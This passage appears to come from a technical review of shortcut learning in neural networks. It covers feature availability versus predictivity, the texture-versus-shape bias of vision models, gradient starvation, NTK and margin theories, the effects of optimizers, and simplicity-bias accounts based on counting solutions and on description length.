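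Colour, as well as size, affected the network's preference for a blue circle. The preference fell when the circle's hue varied from image to image, and fell again when the blue was closer to the green of another class. The second change also made the colour less informative, so it did not change availability alone.

### Birds, faces and their surroundings

Hermann and colleagues tested natural images using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto scenes of land or water. They trained ResNet-18 on 1,200 images to tell waterbirds from landbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while they raised the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on new images where the background matched the bird and fell sharply where it didn't. An optimal classifier would have been far less sensitive to the background's predictivity. The result was similar on CelebA,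 a dataset of celebrity portraits, where a network trained to predict the label "attractive" relied too much on whether the person was smiling.

The researchers concluded that the background must be more available than the bird, because predictivity could not explain the preference. But a network that learns the intended feature will still misidentify it in some examples, as with the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR. If it misidentifies one bird in ten, the background may be the more reliable predictor in practice.

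The next experiment is more informative because the researchers changed the images themselves. They enlarged the bird, or they altered the background by blanking out squares, removing colour, blurring it or adding noise. In general, the weaker the background became, the more the networks relied on the bird. The same happened when the researchers retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. These changes resemble amplification, but they can also destroy information. A heavily blurred forest is harder to tell from a lake, so part of the effect may come from the background becoming less predictive.

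### How much texture is in the picture

These results affect how to interpret the dispute over whether ImageNet classifiers prefer texture to shape. In the 2019 conflict images, the texture covers the background as well as the object. When Wolff and Wolff tested a trained ResNet-50 on those images, 21% of its shape-or-texture answers matched the shape. That share rose to 66% when they masked the texture outside the object, and to 88% when they also shrank the object to half its size, although the network then gave more answers that matched neither cue.

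The network was the same throughout, so training cannot explain the change. A score from conflict images depends both on what the network learned and on how much of each cue the experimenter put into the images. Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with new images they designed to make shape and texture equally easy to recognise. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the older images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference.

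Training data also affect which features a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial images, then removed one kind of feature at a time. The networks depended most on local shape in everyday photographs, while colour mattered much more in most of the medical datasets. Texture mattered more in aerial images than in either of the other domains. Fields and housing estates differ mainly in their surface patterns, so the networks trained on aerial images may simply have learned what predicted the label.

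### Images with several shortcuts

Real photographs usually contain more than two competing features. To study this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. The car's own appearance always indicates the correct type.

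A ResNet-50 with ordinary training classified 97.6% of images correctly when the test images had the same mixture as the training set. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when only the background was misleading, by 11 when only the second object was, and by 69 when both were. Testing one shortcut at a time would have missed most of this drop, because the other shortcut still supported the right answer.

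Li and colleagues then tried to remove the network's reliance on one shortcut. Reweighting the training images according to the second object cut the drop caused by that object from 11 points to less than 1, but raised the drop caused by a misleading background from 15 points to 31. Reweighting by background had the opposite effect, raising the drop caused by the second object from 11 points to 27.

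A method that resamples the training images had a larger effect, increasing one drop from 15 points to 60. Some of that increase may come from having fewer cars to learn from, because the method discards about 90% of the images to make the groups equal in size. Reweighting doesn't discard images, so it gives better evidence that suppressing one shortcut shifted reliance to the other. The network could have shifted to the car, which was perfectly predictive, but the remaining shortcut was presumably more available.

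The paper reports the same pattern in ImageNet, where photographs of cartons often carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Placing a similar watermark on every test image cut ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training the network to rely less on texture made it slightly more dependent on the watermark, which then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 without that training. But ImageNet's test set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so the difference amounts to three images. UrbanCars provides much stronger support for the general claim.

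### Where current vision models stand

Burgert and colleagues also ran their smoothing and shuffling tests on newer networks and on people. Recent models rely less on texture and small details than the networks in the original dispute.

| Observer | Accuracy kept without texture | Accuracy kept without local shape |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
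| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 91% | 61% |
| ViT, a transformer | 92% | 64% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images and captions | 95% | 76% |
| People | 98% | 76% |

Comparing the two columns is risky, for the reason Jiang and colleagues gave, but comparing models within a column is safer. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so differences in training must account for much of the improvement. Burgert and colleagues caution that some modern training methods alter images much as their tests do, which could inflate the newer models' scores.

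A model that stays accurate when texture is removed may still not recognise whole shapes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested for whole-shape recognition in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. The tiles might show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so a model can only get both pictures right by using the arrangement.

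A standard vision transformer classified both pictures correctly in 24% of pairs. SigLIP, a model of the same type trained on images and captions, did so in 78%, even though the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. One version of DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, reached 61%. Doshi and colleagues also found that training on images with scrambled textures made networks classify by shape far more often in conflict tests, with little or no gain on the tile test. Such training may weaken a network's use of texture without improving its use of shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) accordingly describes the change in its own shape-leaning classifier as a shift in preference rather than a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

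Models still rely on shape less than people do in conflict tests. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) studied vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model. When these models' answers on the 2019 images matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 53% to 74% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. Texture takes up too much space in the images, so these figures probably understate the models' use of shape.

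*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) is the newest comparison. One of its tests combines the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another, though it does not set texture directly against shape. People chose the coarse structure 80% of the time, while four current open models from the Gemma, InternVL and Qwen families chose it between 42% and 60% of the time. Prompting the models to use one of the two cues moved their answers by no more than 15 points, but prompting could switch them almost completely between a picture and the words printed over it. Probes found that several of the cues that prompting had little effect on were only weakly decodable from the information reaching the language model, and a prompt can't make a model use a feature that its image network has mostly discarded.

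### Is availability a circular explanation?

Hermann and colleagues introduce availability as whatever makes a model more likely to use a feature than statistics alone would predict. As a definition, this could be called circular, and their first conclusion about Waterbirds has this weakness. They observed that networks relied too much on the background and inferred that it was more available, so they could not then use its availability to explain the reliance.

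A definition of shortcuts based on use can explain little. Under the definition in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, any classifier with an accuracy between 0 and 100% has a shortcut, as long as some feature always identifies the class correctly. It therefore can't distinguish the features that networks will favour from those they will neglect.

The objection doesn't apply to the synthetic experiments, where the researchers set availability before training. Amplification had little effect on linear networks, which shows that the hypothesis could have failed. Wolff and Wolff's swap is an even clearer test, because swapping the sizes had to reverse any prediction based on size alone.

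Another way to avoid circularity is to use features whose difficulty mathematicians have already studied. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) builds features from parity, which extends XOR to longer strings of bits. The label depends on whether a hidden subset of about half the bits contains an odd number of ones. A longer string has more possible subsets to search, so the string's length sets the feature's availability, while random errors in the labels set the feature's predictivity.

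Longer parities are harder to extract, but how hard a given length is depends on the network. Paren found that transformers handled noisy features better than fully connected networks did, but handled long parities worse. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used different training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause of the difference.

Paren suggests that most proposed measures of simplicity will agree except in specially constructed examples, because each reflects how much information it takes to describe the feature. Amplification and size are exceptions, since making a feature stronger hardly changes its description. Availability therefore seems to depend on at least the strength of a feature's signal and the computation needed to extract it.

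Ease of extraction is harder to measure independently for natural images. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, 2024) measured the complexity of 10,000 features in an ImageNet classifier and found that simpler ones dominated early in training. But the features came from the trained network's final layers, so the sample leaves out any that the network failed to learn. The earlier measures, decodability in an untrained network and training time on each feature alone, avoid that problem.

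## Explanations from the course of gradient descent

Networks tend to rely on the feature with the stronger signal. Even the two-weight linear model of red circles (class A) and blue squares (class B) shows how gradient descent can produce that preference. Suppose colour is now coded as +2 for red and −2 for blue, while shape is still +1 or −1, so colour has twice the amplitude.

Let *a* be the weight on colour and *b* the weight on shape. The margin, or score in favour of the correct class, is *m* = 2*a* + *b* for every training image, and the loss is log(1 + e^−*m*). Let *r* = 1/(1 + e^*m*), the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. The slope of the loss is −2*r* with respect to *a* and −*r* with respect to *b*. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds twice as much to *a* as to *b*, so if both weights start at zero, *a* = 2*b* throughout training.

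Colour then contributes 2*a* = 4*b* to a red circle's score, and shape contributes *b*. The amplitude counts twice, because it makes the weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight. When colour and shape conflict, the model therefore classifies by colour. A blue circle scores −4*b* + *b* = −3*b*, which puts it in class B, and a red square scores 4*b* − *b* = 3*b*, which puts it in class A.

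Both slopes contain the factor *r*, which shrinks as the model fits the labels. Colour contributes four-fifths of the fit, so it causes most of the reduction in shape's gradient. The table shows the two contributions over training time, which is the number of steps multiplied by a small step size.

| Training time | Colour's contribution | Shape's contribution | Shape's contribution when trained without colour | Remaining factor *r* |
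|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 0.021 |
| 100 | 4.96 | 1.24 | 4.57 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 6.81 | 1.70 | 6.90 | 0.0002 |

Longer training does not remove the imbalance. When a linear model can classify the data perfectly, no finite weights minimize the loss, so the weights keep growing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, from any starting point, the ratio between the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. This is the solution whose smallest margin is largest for a given length of the weight vector, √(*a*² + *b*²), and in this example it has *a* = 2*b*.

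However, the error in the weights' direction shrinks very slowly, with the logarithm of training time. If shape's weight starts at 4 and colour's at zero, the model classifies the conflict examples by shape until a training time of about 8,600. It classifies every training image correctly from the start, with *r* below 2%. The starting weights can therefore affect which feature the model relies on for as long as anyone is likely to train it.

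### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for what happens when one feature appears in every example of a class and another appears in only a fraction of them. The common feature reduces the gradient for the rare one, so the network learns the rare one more slowly.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general account. They treat the network's output as a linear function of its weights, an approximation that holds for very wide networks. They then record how each training output would change with each weight, and break this table of numbers into independent components by singular value decomposition. Each component counts as a feature, with a strength *s*, and the trained network has a response *z* to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

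d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0,

which means that strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens with two classes and two features of unequal strength that overlap slightly in the training examples. The proof uses cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights, which gives the loss a finite minimum.

The same effect appears in the colour-and-shape model with an added penalty of 0.005 × (*a*² + *b*²). Although shape is the same in every case, its contribution settles at 3.36 if colour is absent, 1.96 if colour has amplitude 1, 0.93 if it has amplitude 2, and 0.34 if it has amplitude 4.

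The theorem doesn't cover this model, because the "features" in the theorem need not be properties that a person would name. Colour and shape never vary separately in the training images, so the decomposition finds a single feature that combines them. Hermann and colleagues also object that this notion of strength mixes predictivity with availability.

In a small experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues found that a slight change in the training data can make a network neglect a feature. They trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and the Adam optimizer did not restore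 the curved boundary.

### When the losing feature gets almost nothing

In the linear model, shape still supplies a fifth of the score, but the networks that Shah and colleagues trained ignored the complex features completely. Something missing from the linear model must therefore make the imbalance between features more extreme.

Extra layers can greatly widen the gap between two features' contributions. Suppose colour has an input value of 2 and shape has a value of 1, and each passes through its own hidden unit, so that its overall weight is the product of two weights. The gradient for either weight is proportional to the other, so the product grows in proportion to its current size, and colour's grows at twice the rate of shape's. If both products start at 0.0001, then by the time colour's has grown 20,000-fold to 2, shape's has grown by the square root of that factor, about 141, to 0.014.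 The contributions are then 4 and 0.014, a ratio of more than 280 to 1. This depends on the features having separate units. In a linear network where every hidden unit received both features, the ratio would remain close to 4 to 1.

Dragutinović and colleagues describe a similar pattern in two-layer linear networks trained with squared error. Starting from small weights, gradient descent learns the main components of the relationship between inputs and labels one at a time, from strongest to weakest. The time it takes to learn each component is inversely proportional to that component's strength.

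A complex feature may provide almost no gradient at the start of training, even if its amplitude is large. Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about such a case, in which one input is a linear feature with values −1 and +1, another is a three-band feature that is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, and the rest are random noise. Like the slab features, the three-band feature is uncorrelated with the label. A ReLU unit could detect it by responding to only one of the outer bands, but with small random weights and many noise inputs, the noise largely determines when a unit is active.

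The theorem concerns a network with *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *k* ReLU units. Its output weights stay fixed at random signs, and its hidden weights start very small. It is trained on large random batches drawn from roughly *d*² or more examples. The loss is the hinge loss, which is zero for any example with a margin of at least 1. After a fixed number of steps, with high probability, the network makes almost no errors on new data. Each hidden unit's weight on the linear feature is then close to 2/√*k* in size, roughly √*d* times as large as its weight on the three-band feature, which has barely moved from its starting value.

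This proves that a network can fit the data before it learns the complex feature at all. It leaves open what very long training with cross-entropy would do, because that loss never reaches zero, so some gradient always remains.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) define simplicity bias without naming features in advance. A network has it if a few directions in the input determine its output, even though another network could classify accurately from the rest of the input. To test this, they combine the part of one input that lies along those directions with the remaining part of another. If the network has the bias, its output should be nearly the same as for the first input.

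Their main theorem allows any number of features, as long as these are independent of each other within each class. One feature must be linearly separable, and at least one other must be perfectly predictive but require a nonlinear boundary. They proved that if training converges, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, trained on cross-entropy, ends up depending only on the linear feature. The hidden weights can move substantially during training. The proof requires the linear feature's values to be at least 1 in absolute value, while the nonlinear features must separate values of 0 from values of ±1. The linear feature is therefore strong as well as simple, so the theorem doesn't show what happens when the simple feature is weak.

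Morwani and colleagues then trained small networks on 2,048 image features from a ResNet-50. On Waterbirds, three directions in the feature space were nearly enough to maintain accuracy. Accuracy was 91.9% on the original inputs and 91.5% when everything outside those directions came from another image, but it fell to 62.5% when the part along the three directions did. Replacing everything outside the three directions still changed the network's scores by about a quarter of their size, so the network wasn't fully invariant to the rest of the input. The three directions also don't have to correspond to one visible property. For example, the colour-and-shape model uses only one direction, which combines both features.

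### The neural tangent kernel

Much of the theory tracks how a network's outputs, rather than its weights, change during training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures, for any two inputs, how much a small gradient step on one changes the output for the other. It is the sum, over all weights, of the product of the two outputs' derivatives with respect to each weight.

For the linear model, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. A red circle is (2, 1) and a blue circle is (−2, 1), so their kernel is 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3. The kernel of a red circle with itself is 5. Each step that raises the red circle's score by 5 therefore lowers the blue circle's by 3. If the two amplitudes were equal, the kernel between the red and blue circles would be zero, and the blue circle's score would never change.

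In most networks the kernel changes during training. But in an infinitely wide network with the standard scaling of the starting weights, the weights barely move and the kernel stays fixed, which is called the lazy regime. The kernel's eigenfunctions are then fixed patterns of output over the data, and training adjusts each one independently of the others. With squared error, the network's remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^−ηλ*t*, where η is the step size and *t* the number of steps, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

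Hermann and colleagues used this framework to explain their finding that nonlinear networks preferred amplified features while linear ones mostly did not. They studied very wide two-layer networks, approximating the spread of each class as very small and the ReLU kernel as a quadratic function.

To measure sensitivity, they compare the prediction function for the original amplitudes with the one for a rescaled feature amplitude. The alignment between the two functions is 1 if they are the same apart from an overall multiplier. A feature's sensitivity is a derivative of this alignment with respect to that feature's scale, and they count a difference between the two features' sensitivities as an availability bias.

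For a linear network, they proved that the difference is zero for derivatives of every order. For a ReLU network it is zero up to the eighth derivative, and the ninth gives

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (*a*₁*a*₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²) / (*a*₁²μ₁² + *a*₂²μ₂²)⁹,

where ζ is a feature's sensitivity, *a* its amplitude, and μ the distance of each class's mean from zero before amplification. With equal predictivity, μ₁ = μ₂, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger amplitude.

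### Why a linear network can be "unbiased" and still favour colour

The first of these results is consistent with the worked example, in which a linear model relies on colour four times as much as on shape, though the two seem to conflict until the measure is taken into account. For a linear network, Hermann and colleagues found a single eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. Written in terms of the features before amplification, it is proportional to *a*₁²μ₁*z*₁ + *a*₂²μ₂*z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the features' values. With amplitudes 2 and 1 and equal μ, it weights the features 4 to 1, as in the worked example.

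The sensitivity measure doesn't depend on that ratio. Rescaling a feature only multiplies the one eigenfunction by a different constant, which doesn't change the alignment. The alignment is 1 for all amplitudes, so all its derivatives are zero. The theorem shows that the linear network has only one pattern to use, and that pattern may itself depend mostly on the amplified feature.

The measure doesn't explain why the linear networks in the experiments showed little bias. This may be because the classes overlapped, which let the weights compensate for amplitude. The theorem assumes very small spread, which makes the features almost perfectly predictive, so its setting is closer to the worked example than to the experiments it is meant to explain.

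The ReLU result is also weaker than it first appears. Under the same approximations, with amplitudes 2 and 1, halving the larger feature lowers the alignment by about 24 parts in 100 million, and halving the smaller one lowers it by about 1 part. If the features are doubled instead, the smaller one has the larger effect. The effect is so small, and which feature matters more depends so much on the rescaling, that it can hardly explain the strong preferences in the experiments. Those preferences probably come from changes inside the network that a fixed kernel leaves out.

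### Is margin maximization to blame?

One explanation for shortcuts, suggested by Soudry and colleagues' result, is that gradient descent tends toward a large margin, which a strong feature can provide with a small weight. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed this idea for linear models in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. In their data, the intended feature always predicts the label, a shortcut with ten times the amplitude predicts it 90% of the time, and the other 298 inputs are noise.

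After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on new data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and fitted the exceptions using noise in the inputs. Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the intended feature if there are few enough exceptions, there are enough inputs and the shortcut's amplitude is large enough. They also proved that the model must use only the intended feature if every training example is required to have the same margin and there are more examples than inputs.

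That second result relies on the exceptions. When features are perfectly confounded and have fixed values, every linear model gives all the training examples the same margin, so requiring equal margins doesn't exclude any of them. Changing the loss to discourage large margins doesn't help either, because any loss that depends only on the score 2*a* + *b* has slopes in *a* and *b* in the ratio 2 to 1, so gradient descent from zero still gives colour four-fifths of the score.

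In February 2026, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* made a more general case that margin maximization is not the only cause. It models the data as clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. For a linear network, directions towards the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. The paper also derives each direction's weight after training with squared error. If the cluster means are at right angles, the size of a direction's weight is

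π*L* / (*V* + π*L*²),

where π is the share of examples in the cluster, *L* is the distance of its mean from zero, and *V* is the average variance within clusters.

Suppose 95% of examples lie along a shortcut direction and 5% along another, with *L* = 1 for both. If the clusters have no spread, both directions get a weight of 1. With a variance of 0.25, the shortcut's weight is 0.79 and the other's is 0.17. In this model, the imbalance comes from the unequal group sizes combined with the variation inside each group. It cannot come from a preference for ever-larger margins, because squared error does not reward them.

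The researchers then considered a penalty on the squared output, which Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed to reduce gradient starvation. They proved that as the penalty grows, the relative weights under cross-entropy approach those under squared error, which still favour the shortcut. If the loss is already squared error, the penalty doesn't change the relative weights. A two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters behaved as predicted under both losses.

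This is good evidence against margin maximization as the sole cause, though these shortcuts hold for most training examples rather than all of them. The results for larger networks are harder to interpret. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the researchers constructed "shortcut labels" to match a ResNet-18's test predictions. These labels aligned better with the kernel's top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. But the researchers chose the labels using the predictions, and an ordinary network's kernel also shifts towards what the network is learning, so some of the alignment may result from shortcut learning. A test with patches on MNIST digits avoids the first problem. Enlarging the patch from one pixel to 49 increased its alignment with the kernel's top eigenfunctions.

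### Assumptions that fail in large trained networks

The fixed kernel is the least realistic assumption. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the fixed-kernel limit and that internal representations adapt during training. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that with a fixed kernel, nothing that happens inside the network affects what it learns, and concludes, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." The theorems of Pezeshki and colleagues and of Hermann and colleagues depend on a fixed kernel. The main theorems of Shah and colleagues and of Morwani and colleagues do not, but they cover only networks with one hidden layer.

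The account's prediction that networks learn available features first does seem to carry over to deeper networks. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, Murali, Puli and colleagues found in medical and other image datasets that the features a network's initial layers learn early in training are potential shortcuts, and that an unintended feature becomes a shortcut only if it is easier than the intended one. These findings don't establish that starvation is why networks neglect the other features.

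Most of the theory also assumes plain gradient descent, but large models are usually trained with Adam. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) shows that, in linear models, Adam approaches a different maximum-margin solution, which limits the largest single weight instead of the length of the weight vector. That result is for Adam without the small constant it normally adds to avoid dividing by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, proved that with a sufficiently small constant, Adam first comes close to the same solution and moves towards the gradient-descent one only much later. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, the delay grows exponentially with the inverse of the constant, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch.

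Adam's early solution gives colour and shape equal weights, so their contributions are 2 to 1 and colour still wins. The optimizer can change the outcome when there are more features. Suppose two more features of amplitude 1 always agree with shape in training, and colour conflicts with all three in a test image. Colour then outweighs the three by 4 to 3 with gradient descent, but they outweigh colour by 3 to 2 with Adam.

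Vasudeva and colleagues proved that the optimizer can also affect how complex a boundary the network learns. In their data, one class forms two clusters and the other forms one, so the best boundary is bent. A two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent learns a straight boundary that depends on only one coordinate. With a simplified Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient, the network learns a bent boundary that depends on both. The proof uses a loss whose gradient never shrinks as the network fits the examples, so starvation cannot explain the straight boundary. Dragutinović and colleagues studied Muon, an optimizer that departs further from gradient descent. In their linear theory, a simplified Muon learns all the components at the same speed. They report that the language model DeepSeek-V4 was trained with Muon.

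Large networks also often begin a new task with weights from earlier training, which may already favour one of the features. In the worked example, shape decided the conflict examples for a long time only because its weight started at 4. A theorem that assumes small random initial weights can't predict which feature a pretrained network will use without some measure of what the network has already learned.

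## Explanations from the number of solutions and their description length

Some researchers explain which feature a network relies on by how many weight settings use each feature, without following training step by step. Many weight settings fit the training data perfectly. If most of these use colour and few use shape, a training method with no bias toward either feature will usually end at a setting that uses colour. Scimeca and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2021, after comparing cues that all predicted the label perfectly.

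### Equally predictive cues in drawings and faces

Their main dataset, DSprites, contains small images of a single figure, such as a square or an ellipse, on a black background. The researchers added colours, then built a training set with three classes, each of which could be identified from colour, shape, scale (the figure's size) or orientation alone. They trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network called ResNet20 and a vision transformer, each from ten random starting points, and tested them on all combinations of the four cues.

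All three designs relied mainly on colour, scoring close to 100% when colour determined the correct answer. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33% when any other cue determined it, as a network using only colour would. ResNet20 also relied somewhat on scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers let colour vary at random in the training images, scale became the main cue. They trained the transformer with SGD and the other two networks with Adam, so the preference for colour doesn't depend on one design or one optimizer.

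The other dataset, UTKFace, has about 33,000 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. All three designs relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but none of these cues fully explained the networks' accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks were using skin colour, though they did not vary it separately from other facial features.

### How common each kind of solution is

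The researchers measured a cue's complexity by the size of the network needed to learn it. They trained versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of parameters (adjustable numbers such as weights) to label DSprites images by one cue, and recorded the smallest version with a training error below 1%. No version they tried could learn orientation.

| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank in ResNet20's reliance | Rank by basin size |
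|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Ranking the cues by parameter count gives the same order as ranking them by how much ResNet20 relies on them. A random ranking would match that order one time in 24.

The last column comes from an experiment on basins of attraction. A cue's basin is the set of starting weights from which training leads to a network that uses that cue. To find a solution for each cue, the researchers trained ResNet20 on images in which the cues varied independently and only one determined the label. They then randomly changed its weights, retrained it on the confounded images and checked which cue it used. Networks that began near a colour solution still used colour after large changes, while those that began near another cue's solution increasingly switched to colour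 as the changes grew.

The basins were largest for colour, followed by shape, scale and orientation, but ResNet20 relied more on scale than on shape. For faces the order was ethnicity, gender, age, which matches the preference, although the retrained networks did not settle clearly on any one cue. Basin size is only indirect evidence about the number of solutions, because it depends on where gradient descent leads, which is what the number of solutions is supposed to explain.

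Scimeca and colleagues also connected a colour solution to an orientation solution by a curve through weight space along which the loss on the confounded images stayed close to zero. Networks along the curve used colour until near the orientation end, then switched quickly to orientation. This fits the idea that colour solutions are more common, but one curve is a very small sample of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

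They also found that the loss rose more gently around colour solutions than around orientation solutions. Such flatness is sometimes taken as a sign that a solution occupies a large region. But it predicted the face results poorly, because networks relied on gender more than on age even though the loss was steepest around gender solutions.

### Why simple rules occupy more of weight space

In a hypothetical network with 100 weights, each either 0 or 1, a colour rule requires particular values for 10 weights and a shape rule requires particular values for 30. The remaining weights make no difference in each case. Random weights implement the colour rule with probability 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, and the shape rule with probability 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. Both rules fit the confounded data, but about a million times as many weight settings implement the colour rule as the shape rule.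 Specifying the colour rule in this network takes 10 bits and specifying the shape rule takes 30, so the rule with the shorter description has more solutions.

Real networks do not divide their weights so neatly. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that a similar relationship should still hold. They applied a general result from algorithmic information theory:

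P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

*P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights make the network compute the function *f*. *K*(*f*) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No procedure can calculate this length in general, so researchers estimate it, for example by measuring how far a compression algorithm can shrink a list of the function's outputs. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function.

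The result is an upper bound, so complex functions must be rare, but simple functions may be rare too. A separate statistical argument suggests that randomly sampled functions will usually be close to the bound. The bound applies only if the procedure for turning weights into a function is simple and many weight settings give the same function. Even then, it shows only what form a bias would take, without proving that a network has one.

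Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for a bias toward simple functions in a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many orders of magnitude more often than others, and all the common ones had low complexity.

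Explaining the DSprites result requires a bias of this size. Four cues with three values each make 81 combinations, and the training data cover only three of them. That leaves 3⁷⁸ rules that fit the data, or about 10³⁷, and hardly any of them follow a single cue. If every rule were equally likely, a trained network's answers would typically match the colour rule on about 36% of the combinations.

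Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, worked out how strong the bias toward simple functions must be to keep complex ones from dominating. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*, so the probability of each function must fall about as fast. In their seven-input networks with ordinary starting weights, the probability did fall about that fast. Random weights produced simple and complex functions about equally often overall, although each complex function was very unlikely.

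They then weakened the bias by drawing much larger random weights in networks with tanh units. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this no longer offset the much larger number of complex functions. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, these networks made more errors on the other 64 than networks with smaller initial weights did when the correct function was simple. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse when they started with larger weights.

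In this experiment, unlike the 2018 study, the researchers changed the bias and saw the outcome of training change. Larger starting weights also affect how gradient descent proceeds, so the comparison alone can't separate that effect from the effect of the bias. However, Mingard and colleagues could use the random-weight probabilities and the fit to the data to predict the complexity of the functions that training found, without simulating training.

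Their calculation implies that if training picks at random among the weight settings that fit a training set *S*, adding confounded images does not change the odds between the colour rule and the shape rule. The probability of ending with a particular function *f* that fits *S* is then P(*f*)/P(*S*), where P(*S*) is the probability that random weights fit *S*. Both rules fit the confounded images, so P(*f*) for each is divided by the same P(*S*).

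### Model bits and data bits

Marty and colleagues reach a similar result by treating learning as compression. Someone who wants to send the training labels to a person who already has the images can first send a model, then send whatever information the model's predictions leave out. The expected cost, apart from a constant that is the same for every model, is

total cost = *L* + *N* × *D*,

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of excess bits per label. *D* is zero if the model predicts as well as possible. An ideal learner of this kind chooses the model with the lowest total.

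Suppose a simple feature takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.2 excess bits per label, which corresponds to a predictivity of about 97% if the two classes are balanced and another feature is perfectly predictive. A complex feature takes 5,000 bits and leaves no excess. The total description lengths are equal when 1,000 + 0.2*N* = 5,000, so *N* = 20,000 examples. The simple feature gives the shorter total below that number and the complex feature above it.

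| Training examples | Simple feature, 0.2 excess bits | Complex feature, no excess bits | Simple feature, no excess bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 21,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 201,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

In the last column, the simple feature is also perfectly predictive, so *D* is zero for both features. The description using the simple feature is 4,000 bits shorter for any amount of data. More data of the same kind therefore never gives the complex feature an advantage. This is an inference from the formula, and Marty and colleagues do not report an experiment in which two perfectly predictive features compete.

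A small number of exceptions to the simple feature would change the result. If the simple feature has a predictivity of 99.9%, *D* is about 0.011 bits and the two total description lengths become equal at roughly 350,000 examples. Only about 350 of these would contradict the simple feature, but beyond that point the complex feature would give the shorter description. Millions of confounded examples could not have this effect.

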